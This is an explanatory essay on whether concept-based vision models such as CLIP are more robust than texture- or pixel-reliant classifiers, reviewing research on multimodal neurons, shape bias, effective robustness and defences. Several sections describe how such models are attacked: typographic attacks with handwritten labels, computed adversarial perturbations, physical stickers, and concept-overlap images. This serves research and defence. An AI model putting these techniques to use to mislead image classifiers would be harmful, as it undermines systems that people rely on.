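# Are vision models that reason in concepts more robust than models that reason in pixels?

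## What it means for a vision model to reason in concepts or in pixels

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it to an apple and ran a photograph of it through CLIP, the company's image model. CLIP labelled the apple an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it gave this label more confidence than it had given to the apple without the paper. But the same model beat existing systems at recognising objects in sketches and cartoons.

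Both results plausibly have the same cause. Some of CLIP's internal features respond to a subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word, and CLIP's decisions depend heavily on these features. Other image models rely more on textures and fine pixel patterns. Which kind of model is more robust when images are unfamiliar, misleading or tampered with?

Every vision model takes pixels as input. An image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, which a neural network processes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, called neurons, and a neuron's output rises when its input contains a particular pattern. Saying that a model "reasons in concepts" describes what its final decision is based on and doesn't imply that the network deliberates.

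A concept representation is an internal feature that responds to the same meaning in different forms, such as a photo of a spider, a sketch of one and the word "spider". A pixel-level feature responds to local appearance, such as a texture, an edge pattern or a pattern too faint for people to see. Real models contain both. OpenAI described CLIP's difference from earlier deep networks as "a matter of degree", since abstract features also dominate the top layers of many earlier networks.

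### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP now refers to a family of models trained in the same way. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built the first from two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The researchers trained the networks on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it.

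Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 image–caption pairs. For every image and every caption in the batch, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a score that is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. That makes over a billion scores, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. Each image then becomes a multiple-choice question with all the captions as options. For a batch of *N* pairs, the loss for the images is

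$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij})}$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the scaled similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption, and the loss falls as that probability rises. A second loss treats each caption as a question with all the images as options. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the average of the two.

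This objective requires the model to match images to whole captions, without predicting the captions' exact words. Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to predict those words, but it learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted which words occurred, ignoring their order. Switching from predicting words to matching whole captions made learning another four times more efficient. Matching also encourages the image encoder to form concepts. Two pictures of spiders may share hardly any pixels, but their captions overlap, so a feature that responds to both pictures helps to reduce the loss. However, training can also reward a pixel-level feature, such as a texture, if it reliably goes with a certain caption.

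Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories on which nobody has specifically trained it. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of a spider." and the like, and the model picks the text whose embedding lies closest to the image's. In symbols, the probability of class *k* for an image *x* is

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(f(x),\,g(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

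Here *f* is the image encoder, *g* is the text encoder, *t<sub>k</sub>* is the text for class *k*, *K* is the number of classes, and cos is cosine similarity. The exponentials and the division form a softmax, which turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to one. The temperature τ sets how sharply the model separates close scores. CLIP learns τ during training, and Radford and colleagues capped its inverse at 100. At that cap, small gaps matter a lot. If an image scored 0.28 against "spider" and 0.25 against "crab", the odds would be about twenty to one for the spider.

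Because the probabilities must add up to one over the texts supplied, the answer depends on which texts are supplied. "An apple with a note saying iPod" can win only if somebody has included it as an option. The answer also depends on how the labels are worded. For example, ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane, and the word "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by putting each label into the template "A photo of a". Their best zero-shot CLIP model reached 76.2% without needing any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures, which matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used network that had been trained on them.

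### The evidence that CLIP holds concepts

High accuracy alone does not show that a model uses concepts, so researchers have to look inside it. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image encoders of several CLIP models. They collected the images that made each neuron respond most, generated artificial images to increase its response further, and fed the network pictures of printed English words.

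The best-known result is a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP's second-to-last layer. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image network. That neuron responds to photographed faces but little or not at all to drawn faces or text. Other CLIP neurons respond just as broadly. One for yellow responds to the colour and to the printed words "banana" and "lemon".

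Showing only the images that activate a neuron most strongly risks cherry-picking, so the researchers also checked weaker responses. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, they hand-labelled about 650 images across its whole range of activation. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump, while pictures of associates such as Mike Pence produced a weaker response. The researchers also examined a random sample of 50 neurons from the final layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

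Goh and colleagues drew a parallel with the human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, had found neurons in the medial temporal lobe that responded to very different pictures of one person or landmark, and in some cases to the written name. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including in costume, to sketches of her and to her written name. The abstraction is partial even in the brain. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded from 17 epilepsy patients and found 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, of which only 86 also responded to the matching written name.

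The parallel is suggestive, but we can learn little about robustness from it. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) regard these cells as building blocks of memory for events. They also describe the patient H.M., who could not form new memories after surgeons removed the medial temporal lobe on both sides, but still performed about as well as other people on perceptual tasks. The robustness of human vision therefore probably does not depend mainly on the Halle Berry cells. Some neuroscientists also attribute part of these cells' responses to visual similarity. Arruda and Quian Quiroga disagree, partly because the responses come too late to be perceptual.

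A neuron might respond to a concept without the model using that response. Goh and colleagues addressed this with a classifier that sorted ImageNet pictures using only about three CLIP neurons per class, out of a layer of thousands. The correct class was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for blind guessing and 95% for Radford and colleagues' best zero-shot model. The weights also made sense, with bird neurons counting towards magpies and albatrosses, and a string-instrument neuron towards cellos and banjos. So a few concept representations carry much of the information needed to name an object.

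CLIP does not seem to have a single neuron for every concept it recognises. It can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the network spreads this information over many neurons. Textures also remain important. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) searched for the direction in CLIP's embeddings with the greatest influence on its ImageNet decisions. The labels that best fitted that direction were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" in two of OpenAI's models, and "knitted" and "chequered" in a third.

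### Texture, shape and the older classifiers

CLIP is usually compared with a network trained only to label ImageNet photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested such networks on images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. This was evidence against the assumption, which many researchers had held for years, that such networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

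A further test by Geirhos and colleagues explains how a network could succeed by relying on texture. They tested networks that can combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, these networks placed the right label among their top five guesses 70% of the time. When the researchers repainted every training and test picture in the style of a random painting, which destroys the original texture, the figure dropped to 10%. A surprising amount of ImageNet can be solved from small patches of texture, and nothing in the training task pushes a network to use more than that.

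Later work has weakened the texture finding without restoring the old assumption. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, pointed out that many of the hybrid images are barely recognisable. When they allowed ImageNet networks to output any label, 4% of the outputs matched the shape, 21% matched the texture, and the other three quarters matched neither. On cleaner images that show one cue at a time, ResNet-50's bias towards texture was 0.49, almost an even split, compared with 0.77 on the older test.

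Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of forcing a choice between cues. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. When they broke up the shapes of parts by cutting the images into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%.

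This correction mostly changes the name of the cue. Small pieces of contour are still local appearance, so a ResNet-50 that depends on them still relies on pixel-level features. Burgert and colleagues also found that CLIP came closest to people, keeping 76% of its accuracy on the shuffled images. It is less clear how much of that is due to language, since two networks of a similar size trained without captions kept 71% and 73%. A ResNet-50 with an up-to-date training recipe kept 62%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) makes a more direct comparison and found that adding language guidance to the training of ordinary classifiers moved them markedly from texture towards shape, though on a benchmark of very small images.

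A model that recognizes objects by their shape may still lack concepts. For example, its representations of a drawing of a spider and the word "spider" may have nothing in common. Tests of shape against texture measure how much a model relies on local appearance, but they don't establish whether it represents meaning.

### Where different models stand

Four kinds of model come up repeatedly in this debate. They can go on one line, running from pixels to concepts.

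| Kind of model | What it learns to do | What its decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-predicting model | Produce or complete images | How well each possible label accounts for the pixels |
| Texture-reliant classifier | Choose the right label for each training photograph | Mostly local patterns |
| CLIP-like model | Match images with captions | An embedding in which concepts weigh heavily, with textures beside them |
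| Concept bottleneck model | Predict a list of named concepts, then a label | The list of concepts and nothing else |

A model trained to predict pixels can serve as a generative classifier, which picks the label that best explains how the image could have been produced. Its training task puts it at the pixel end, but accounting for a whole image may well require more attention to overall shape than choosing a label does. At the concept end, a concept bottleneck model classifies an image using concepts such as "has wings" or "has a yellow beak", which it must first detect from the pixels. If that detection relies on texture, the final classification inherits the weakness.

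Multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures, belong near CLIP on this line. Most use a vision encoder, often one like CLIP, to process the image and then pass its output to a language model.

### Robust against what?

"Robust" covers at least four different abilities. One is handling distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on, as when a model trained on photographs has to label sketches. These differences aren't designed to fool the model. Models that are more accurate on ordinary test images tend to be more accurate on shifted images too, so researchers often report effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted images beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary test images predicts. For example, if models that score 75% on ordinary photographs usually score 40% on sketches, a model that scores 75% on the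 photographs and 60% on the sketches has an effective robustness of 20 percentage points.

Robustness to spurious features is a narrower property. A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with a label in the training data without making the label true, such as snow for polar bears. A model that depends on the snow will do well on typical images but fail on a polar bear in a zoo or a brown bear in snow.

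Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to alter a model's answer while the image looks the same to people. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the probability of a wrong label, slightly adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability, and repeats until the answer changes.

The label on the apple is a visible change that means something to people as well as to the model, so it belongs to none of these groups. It is a typographic attack, which needs only pen and paper and places misleading text in a picture so that a model reports the word instead of the object.

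A model can gain on one of these abilities and lose on another, as CLIP does. The breadth that lets its neurons respond to a cartoon also lets them respond to writing. Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found a finance neuron that fires for both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and by triggering it they got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. They noted that such attacks work only on models with these multimodal neurons. CLIP's concepts did not protect it from computed noise either. *Pixels still beat text*, an early series of attacks on the model, found it very easy to flip CLIP's labels on small photographs with changes that left them looking much the same.

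Results are mixed for other models too. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on their repainted pictures, it relied far more on shape and coped better with nearly every distortion they tried, but it became more vulnerable to blurring. Kim and colleagues found that 12 networks hardened against adversarial perturbations had not become more sensitive to either shape or texture from the hardening.

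## Three answers to the question

Researchers have given three answers to whether concepts make vision models more robust. The first is that they do. The second is that concepts expose a model to failures that other models don't have. The third is that the choice between concepts and pixels has little effect on robustness, which depends more on the training data, the task and the kind of disturbance. It is possible to hold more than one of these views. OpenAI, for example, argued in a single post that abstraction both explains CLIP's versatility and makes CLIP easy to fool.

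### Concepts as protection

The case for concepts rests on invariance. A feature is invariant to a change if its output stays the same when the image changes in that way. Suppose that *h* is a feature that responds to spiders, *x* is a photograph of a spider and *T*(*x*) is an ink drawing of the same animal. If *h* gives both pictures the same value, then any decision *D* that depends only on *h* stays the same too:

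$$h(T(x)) = h(x)\;\Rightarrow\; D(T(x)) = D(x)$$

A decision that depends on the texture of the spider's hairs has no such protection, because the drawing doesn't reproduce that texture.

This protection should also cover changes that nobody planned for. A texture-reliant model may need training on fog, sketches and statues separately, whereas a feature that responds to the spider itself should work for all three. The gains Geirhos and colleagues got from training on repainted pictures fit this idea, because the training included none of the distortions they tested.

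Human vision seems to work this way. People easily recognise line drawings and cave paintings, and in experiments by Geirhos and colleagues they did much better than neural networks on silhouettes and edge drawings. Shape alone could explain those results, but OpenAI suggested that abstraction may be a mechanism common to natural and artificial vision. Abstraction would also explain why one model can do so many tasks, because once the network has separated an image into ideas, a new task only requires combining them.

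Goh and colleagues gave another reason to expect training on captions to produce such features. Language models readily learn features for topics such as finance or Australia. If CLIP's text encoder keeps these features, its image encoder has to develop visual counterparts, or the embeddings of images and captions won't match.

### Concepts as an opening for attack

The equation above also means that a decision that depends only on *h* can't distinguish a piggy bank from a row of dollar signs if *h* gives both the same value. OpenAI discussed this problem in a post under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". CLIP's neurons generalise "across the literal and the iconic", so an attacker can trigger the feature for a thing by showing its symbol.

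Such an attack is unusually easy to carry out, and Goh and colleagues say a six-year-old could do it. To compute an adversarial perturbation, an attacker typically needs a program and either the model itself or many chances to query it. Earlier physical attacks also took computation, including stickers that made networks classify images as a toaster and a 3D-printed turtle that a network labelled a rifle from every side. For an attack with handwriting, the attacker only needs to know that the model responds to text.

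Written words may be only the most obvious way to mislead these models. OpenAI expected subtler failures wherever a model "over-abstracts" a common pattern, oversimplifying it and then applying it too widely. Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, soon demonstrated conceptual and iconographic attacks on CLIP alongside typographic ones. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that individual neurons often serve several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. They used these overlaps to mass-produce images that mislead CLIP because they contain concepts it wrongly associates with another class. Such attacks work through what a picture shows and don't need faint noise.

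People are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word when the word spells a different colour, which is known as the Stroop effect. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task, and its error rate was very high. They pointed out that CLIP, unlike a person, cannot take longer over a harder image. A model could therefore share the abstractions of human vision without the checks that people apply to them.

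### Data, task and disturbance

CLIP differed from older classifiers in several ways at once, so its success on sketches alone can't show that concepts were responsible. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in classification, and the objective of matching pairs. They concluded that the diversity of the images accounted for almost all of the gain in robustness. Captions helped indirectly by making diverse collections practical, since researchers didn't have to give every image a consistent label.

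On this view, CLIP's concept neurons could be real without being the reason for its robustness. But someone who thinks concepts do explain it can accept much of this argument. The repainted pictures showed that data affect which features a network learns, so diverse images might produce concepts, which then produce robustness. The two sides disagree about whether concepts help cause the robustness or are only a by-product of training on diverse images.

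In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about what "robust" means. They say earlier studies of concept bottleneck models reached opposite conclusions because they measured different things, such as the stability of the final label or of the concepts behind it, under different disturbances. They argue that a bottleneck changes where a model is sensitive, depending on the task and the disturbance, rather than making it more or less robust overall.

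The answer "it depends" has some mathematical support. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model without labels. In reconstruction, the model restores the pixels of an image from a damaged copy. In joint embedding, it learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image. The researchers solved simplified, linear versions of both exactly to determine when each would discard the parts of an image that don't matter for the task.

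Neither method was always better. Reconstruction penalises every error in the pixels, so a model has to use its limited capacity on whatever varies most, even if that is an irrelevant background. Joint embedding therefore requires less careful choice of alterations when the irrelevant features are strong, while reconstruction requires less when they are weak. More data could not make up for badly chosen alterations in either method, although it could in ordinary training with labels. These proofs cover linear models, and an embedding need not contain concepts, so they bear on the dispute only by analogy, but they make it less plausible that predicting pixels is always the worse choice.

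### Two ways to be wrong

The theory behind the dispute starts from the fact that a classifier can respond to too much or to too little. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, defined both errors. Let *D*(*x*) be the classifier's label for an image *x*, and let *o*(*x*) be the true label, meaning the one that an ideal judge would give. In practice the judge is a person. Take an image *x* that the classifier labels correctly and change it into *x*\*. The two errors are then

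$$\text{sensitivity error:}\quad o(x^*) = o(x),\qquad D(x^*) \neq D(x)$$

$$\text{invariance error:}\quad o(x^*) \neq o(x),\qquad D(x^*) = D(x)$$

A model makes a sensitivity error when its output changes but the true label does not, and an invariance error when the true label changes but its output does not.

A data set from the same study makes a convenient example. Jacobsen and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added one pixel to each picture, whose position gave away the digit. Imagine a network that has learned to go by this pixel and ignores the handwriting. Starting from a correctly labelled 7, both errors are easy to produce:

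| Picture | True label | Network's label | Error, compared with the original 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten 7, pixel in the position for 7 | 7 | 7 | None |
| A handwritten 7, pixel in the position for 3 | 7 | 3 | Sensitivity |
| A handwritten 3, pixel in the position for 7 | 3 | 7 | Invariance |

Real networks came close to this caricature. A ResNet made no errors on the training pictures, but it mislabelled 74% of test digits when the researchers left out the extra pixel. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using the rest. When they trained another type of network with an added penalty for leaving information about the label unused, its error rate fell from 57% to 35%.

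They also found excessive invariance in networks trained on ordinary photographs. They built a network that can also run in reverse, so that it loses no information about the image. Only part of its final layer determines the label. They combined that part from one image with the rest of the layer from another, then ran the network in reverse. The picture it produced looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A similar attack worked on a conventional ResNet. Models without CLIP's abstractions can therefore be far too invariant as well.

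The handwritten 3 in the table's last row is an invariance error when compared with the original 7. It is a sensitivity error when compared with a 3 whose pixel is in the right place, because the true label is still 3 but the network's answer has changed to 7. Jacobsen and colleagues show more generally that if changes can be of any size, the same mistake can count as either error, depending on the starting image. Distinguishing the two errors therefore requires a limit on the size of the change.

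### Why curing one error can worsen the other

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, added such a limit. They count only changes for which

$$\lVert x^* - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where the left side measures the distance between the two images in pixel values and ε is a small number. Developers often harden a model by training it to keep its answer fixed for every change within this limit. The hope is that such changes are too small to affect the true label.

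That hope fails because pixel distance is a poor guide to meaning. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple. They then added random noise to the original photograph, which changed it by the same pixel distance but was imperceptible. A model that ignores all changes of this size will miss the pineapple, but one that responds to them may respond to the noise.

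For any image, there is a smallest change that gives it a different true label. Because pixel distance doesn't match human judgement, some images with the original label lie farther away than that. If the protected radius ε is smaller than this label-changing distance, those farther images remain unprotected and the model may still be too sensitive. If ε is larger, the protected region includes an image with a different true label, which the model will get wrong by design.

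A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one labelled example per class would be enough. A new image would take the label of the nearest example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the tradeoff on MNIST because it was the only vision task on which researchers had achieved strong robustness to such changes. A proof guaranteed that one defended model would correctly label at least 87% of the test digits under any permitted change, provided that no such change altered the digit. A member of Tramèr's team edited 50 digits by hand, within the permitted limit, to make them look like different digits. The model's labels matched those of human judges on only 12% of them. In another test, the team changed about 25 pixels per picture.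 When this changed the digit people saw, an undefended network's labels matched theirs 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for five defended networks.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that such a model can score well on ordinary tests because cleaned-up data sets contain features that are too robust. Among MNIST digits, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to a picture hardly affect it, but brightness doesn't make a digit an 8. A model that relies on this kind of feature can be stable and accurate on the test set while missing the few strokes that turn one digit into another. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models hardened against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

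These results don't prove that a concept model must trade one error for the other, because the experiments concern models hardened by pixel distance. But the argument applies to any measure of similarity, including the distance between two embeddings. A concept model escapes the tradeoff only to the extent that its embeddings group images the way the true labels do. CLIP's embeddings place a sketch of a spider close to a photograph of one, which helps, but they also bring the written word "spider" closer, which is harmful if the task is to name the object.

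### Which error is a typographic attack?

The photograph of the plain apple (*x*) and the photograph with the "iPod" label (*x*\*) both show an apple, but CLIP's answer changes from apple to iPod. This is a sensitivity error as Jacobsen and colleagues define it.

Mistaking an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod is an unusual sensitivity error, however. Sensitivity errors usually involve a change that people can't see or don't care about, and the limit ε exists to guarantee this. A paper label turns a patch of red pixels white, which exceeds any small limit, so the attack falls outside the definition that Tramèr and colleagues use. The change is also meaningful, since anyone describing the photograph would probably mention the label, and "iPod" would be the correct answer if the question were what the label says. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change a "nuisance" when it leaves the correct class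 unchanged, so the word on the apple is a nuisance only because the task is to name the fruit.

The attack can also be described as an invariance error if the starting image is a photograph of a real iPod, which CLIP identifies correctly. When the apple labelled "iPod" replaces it, CLIP's answer stays the same even though the correct answer has changed. This description is closer to what OpenAI meant by a fallacy of abstraction, because CLIP responds the same way to the device and its name. It also suggests why making a model less sensitive to small pixel changes would not obviously help. The model has to distinguish a thing from its symbol, so it needs less of a particular kind of invariance.

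### Where the answers make different predictions

The gains on unfamiliar images could come from concepts or from the training data. If they come from concepts, a model trained with captions should handle sketches better than a model trained on the same pictures with plain labels, provided that the captions give it more concept representations. If they come from the data, the two models should be about equally robust, and both should improve when the pictures become more varied. People who stress the dangers of abstraction can accept either result, since they don't deny the gains.

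If word attacks follow from abstraction itself, any model with features that respond to both a thing and its name should be vulnerable. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival explanation. The researchers examined LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images, and found that more than half of the images contained writing. In about 60% of those, the caption repeated at least one of the written words. A model can match these images to their captions by spotting the text, without recognising anything else in the picture. If this is why word attacks work, removing these captions from the training data should weaken the attacks and leave the recognition of sketches intact.

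The three answers also differ on misleading cues, such as snow for polar bears. A model with a separate concept of a polar bear could in principle ignore the snow, so those who credit concepts expect it to depend less on the background. Others expect it to depend more on the background, because CLIP's concepts are loose. Goh and colleagues found a "morning" neuron that also fires for pictures of breakfast, and a polar bear feature that includes such associations may well respond to snow too. If robustness comes from the training data, the model's reliance on snow depends on how often bears and snow appeared together in training, whatever kind of features it has.

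Concept features should resist tiny pixel changes if an attacker can change them only by changing what a picture means. But the network still computes those features from pixels, and an attacker may find a way to activate them without changing the meaning. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric reason to expect this. They estimated the number of independent directions in which images can vary while a model still confidently assigns them to a concept. Natural photographs of one kind of scene vary in roughly 20 directions. For CLIP, the number was over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was no smaller for a prompt of random letters.

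In their account, CLIP's confident matches fill so much of the space of possible images that almost any picture is close to a match for any concept. This would connect the two errors, because a model that confidently matches a concept to far too many images will also switch its answer after a very small change to the image. It would mean that having concepts is not enough, because the model must also reject the countless images that people would never assign to those concepts.

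Finally, can developers remove the failures and keep the gains? If the same abstraction produces both, a repair should reduce the model's ability to recognise things across different renderings. If the failures come from particular data or separable parts of the network, the loss could be small. Two recent studies of typographic attacks support the idea of separable parts. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) sorts CLIP's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of an image, by whether they carry the meaning of the scene or of the written words. Simple interventions on these heads, without retraining, made CLIP substantially more robust to the attacks. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, describe seeing and reading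 as entangled in CLIP, yet suppressing the heads that carry text improved results under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general images by at most 1%. This is evidence that developers can defend against typographic attacks without losing much general accuracy, though it doesn't settle whether the looser associations between concepts are as easy to remove.

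## Whether concepts explain better performance on unfamiliar images

The best evidence that concepts protect a model comes from pictures that ImageNet classifiers find unfamiliar. In 2021, Radford and colleagues tried CLIP on seven collections of such pictures. Later studies have mostly used these five:

- ImageNet-V2, new photographs that researchers collected in nearly the same way as the original test set
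- ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes
- ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches
- ObjectNet, photographs of objects at varied angles and against random backgrounds
- ImageNet-A, photographs that researchers chose because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them

ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, made five times as many mistakes on the seven collections as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The drop in accuracy was much smaller, by up to 75%, for CLIP models used as zero-shot classifiers.

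Crabbé and colleagues report that a large CLIP model from OpenAI and an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet's labels both scored 75% on ImageNet, but across the five collections above, CLIP averaged 72% and the classifier 35%. Some of that difference comes from ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that an ImageNet model misclassified.

### Calculating effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, worked out the prediction on which effective robustness depends. They converted the accuracies of ImageNet-trained models on ordinary and shifted images to log-odds, using the function logit(*a*) = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), and found that the results fall close to a straight line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line. With the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to the five collections,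 it is

$$\text{ER} = a_{\text{shifted}} - \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(0.76\,\operatorname{logit}(a_{\text{ImageNet}}) - 1.49\big)$$

The two models that scored 75% have three-to-one odds of being right, and ln 3 is about 1.10. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.66, which converts back to an accuracy of 34%. The ordinary classifier scored 35%, close to the line's prediction, while CLIP scored 72%, 38 percentage points above it.

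Effective robustness can fall even when a model gets hardly any worse on unfamiliar images. When Crabbé and colleagues trained the same CLIP model further on ImageNet, it reached 85% there and 67% on the shifted images. The line predicts 46% for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness drops from 38 points to 21. Of that 17-point drop, 5 points come from lower accuracy on the shifted images and 12 from the higher prediction.

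Radford and colleagues had run a more revealing version of this experiment, in which they left CLIP's image encoder unchanged and used ImageNet's labels to fit a new linear classifier on top of it. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on sketches. Nearly all of CLIP's advantage in effective robustness disappeared. The encoder held the same concepts as before, and only the weight given to each feature had changed. We therefore can't determine how robust a model will be from a list of the concepts in its encoder.

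### Testing the five possible causes

Earlier work had already ruled out the number of training images as one of the five possible causes that Fang and colleagues separated. Training on a random subset of a data set lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary and shifted images together, so the model stays on the line that relates the two accuracies.

Captions were harder to isolate because ImageNet has labels but no captions. But many of its photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a 2011 release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that people had given their pictures. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 photographs, each with a label and a caption. About 94% of the captions include the name of the class.

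The researchers then trained the same kind of image encoder in two ways, by matching pictures to captions as CLIP does and by predicting labels. Labels were the more efficient teacher, giving 48.7% on ImageNet against 31.5% for captions. For a fair comparison of robustness, the best match is a classifier that saw only 30% of the pictures:

| Test set | Trained with captions | Trained with labels (30% of the pictures) |
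|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5% | 29.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| ObjectNet | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Captions may have helped a little on ObjectNet, but they didn't help on sketches, where concepts should matter most. Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder that OpenAI had already trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but its effective robustness did not improve.

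To test whether the images themselves could explain CLIP's robustness, the researchers turned to YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a joint-embedding method. Then they kept the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class and trained the network to predict that class as a plain label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted images, while a CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. So a model can match CLIP's robustness without any language model, although the labels here still came from people's captions.

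The last two possible explanations for CLIP's robustness were the text prompts and the training objective. In over a hundred trials with different prompts, including class names surrounded by random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell substantially, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Training on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's, but without text, gave little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures, did better than these but was still far less robust than CLIP.

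The conclusion that the training images matter most is well supported, but what makes a set of images good is less clear. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to diversity, but they compared whole collections that differ in many ways and didn't vary diversity on its own.

### Models with many concepts and no extra robustness

These experiments don't rule out concepts as an explanation for robustness, because the captions in ImageNet-Captions may have been too poor to teach a model many concepts. Crabbé and colleagues examined this possibility by looking inside the models. They compared 16 robust CLIP image encoders with less robust models of the same five architectures. The less robust group included CLIP models after further training on ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and three models that Fang and colleagues had trained on ImageNet-Captions.

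The researchers counted concepts using Broden, a collection of 63,305 images marked with 1,197 concepts. These range from scenes and objects, such as "street" and "flower", to textures, colours and materials, such as "swirly", "pink" and "metal". They took a set of directions in each model's embedding space, where a direction is a weighted combination of the numbers in the embedding. For each concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without it and ranked them by how strongly their embeddings pointed in a given direction. The direction counted as encoding the concept if the ranking had an average precision of at least 0.9, where 1 means that every image with the concept ranked above every image without it. A model's score was the number of different concepts it encoded in at least one direction.

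At first, concepts seemed to explain the better performance. Robust CLIP models encoded more of them than ordinary classifiers did, and further training on ImageNet reduced both the number of concepts and the robustness. In CoCa, another model trained on images and text, the number fell from 674 to 530.

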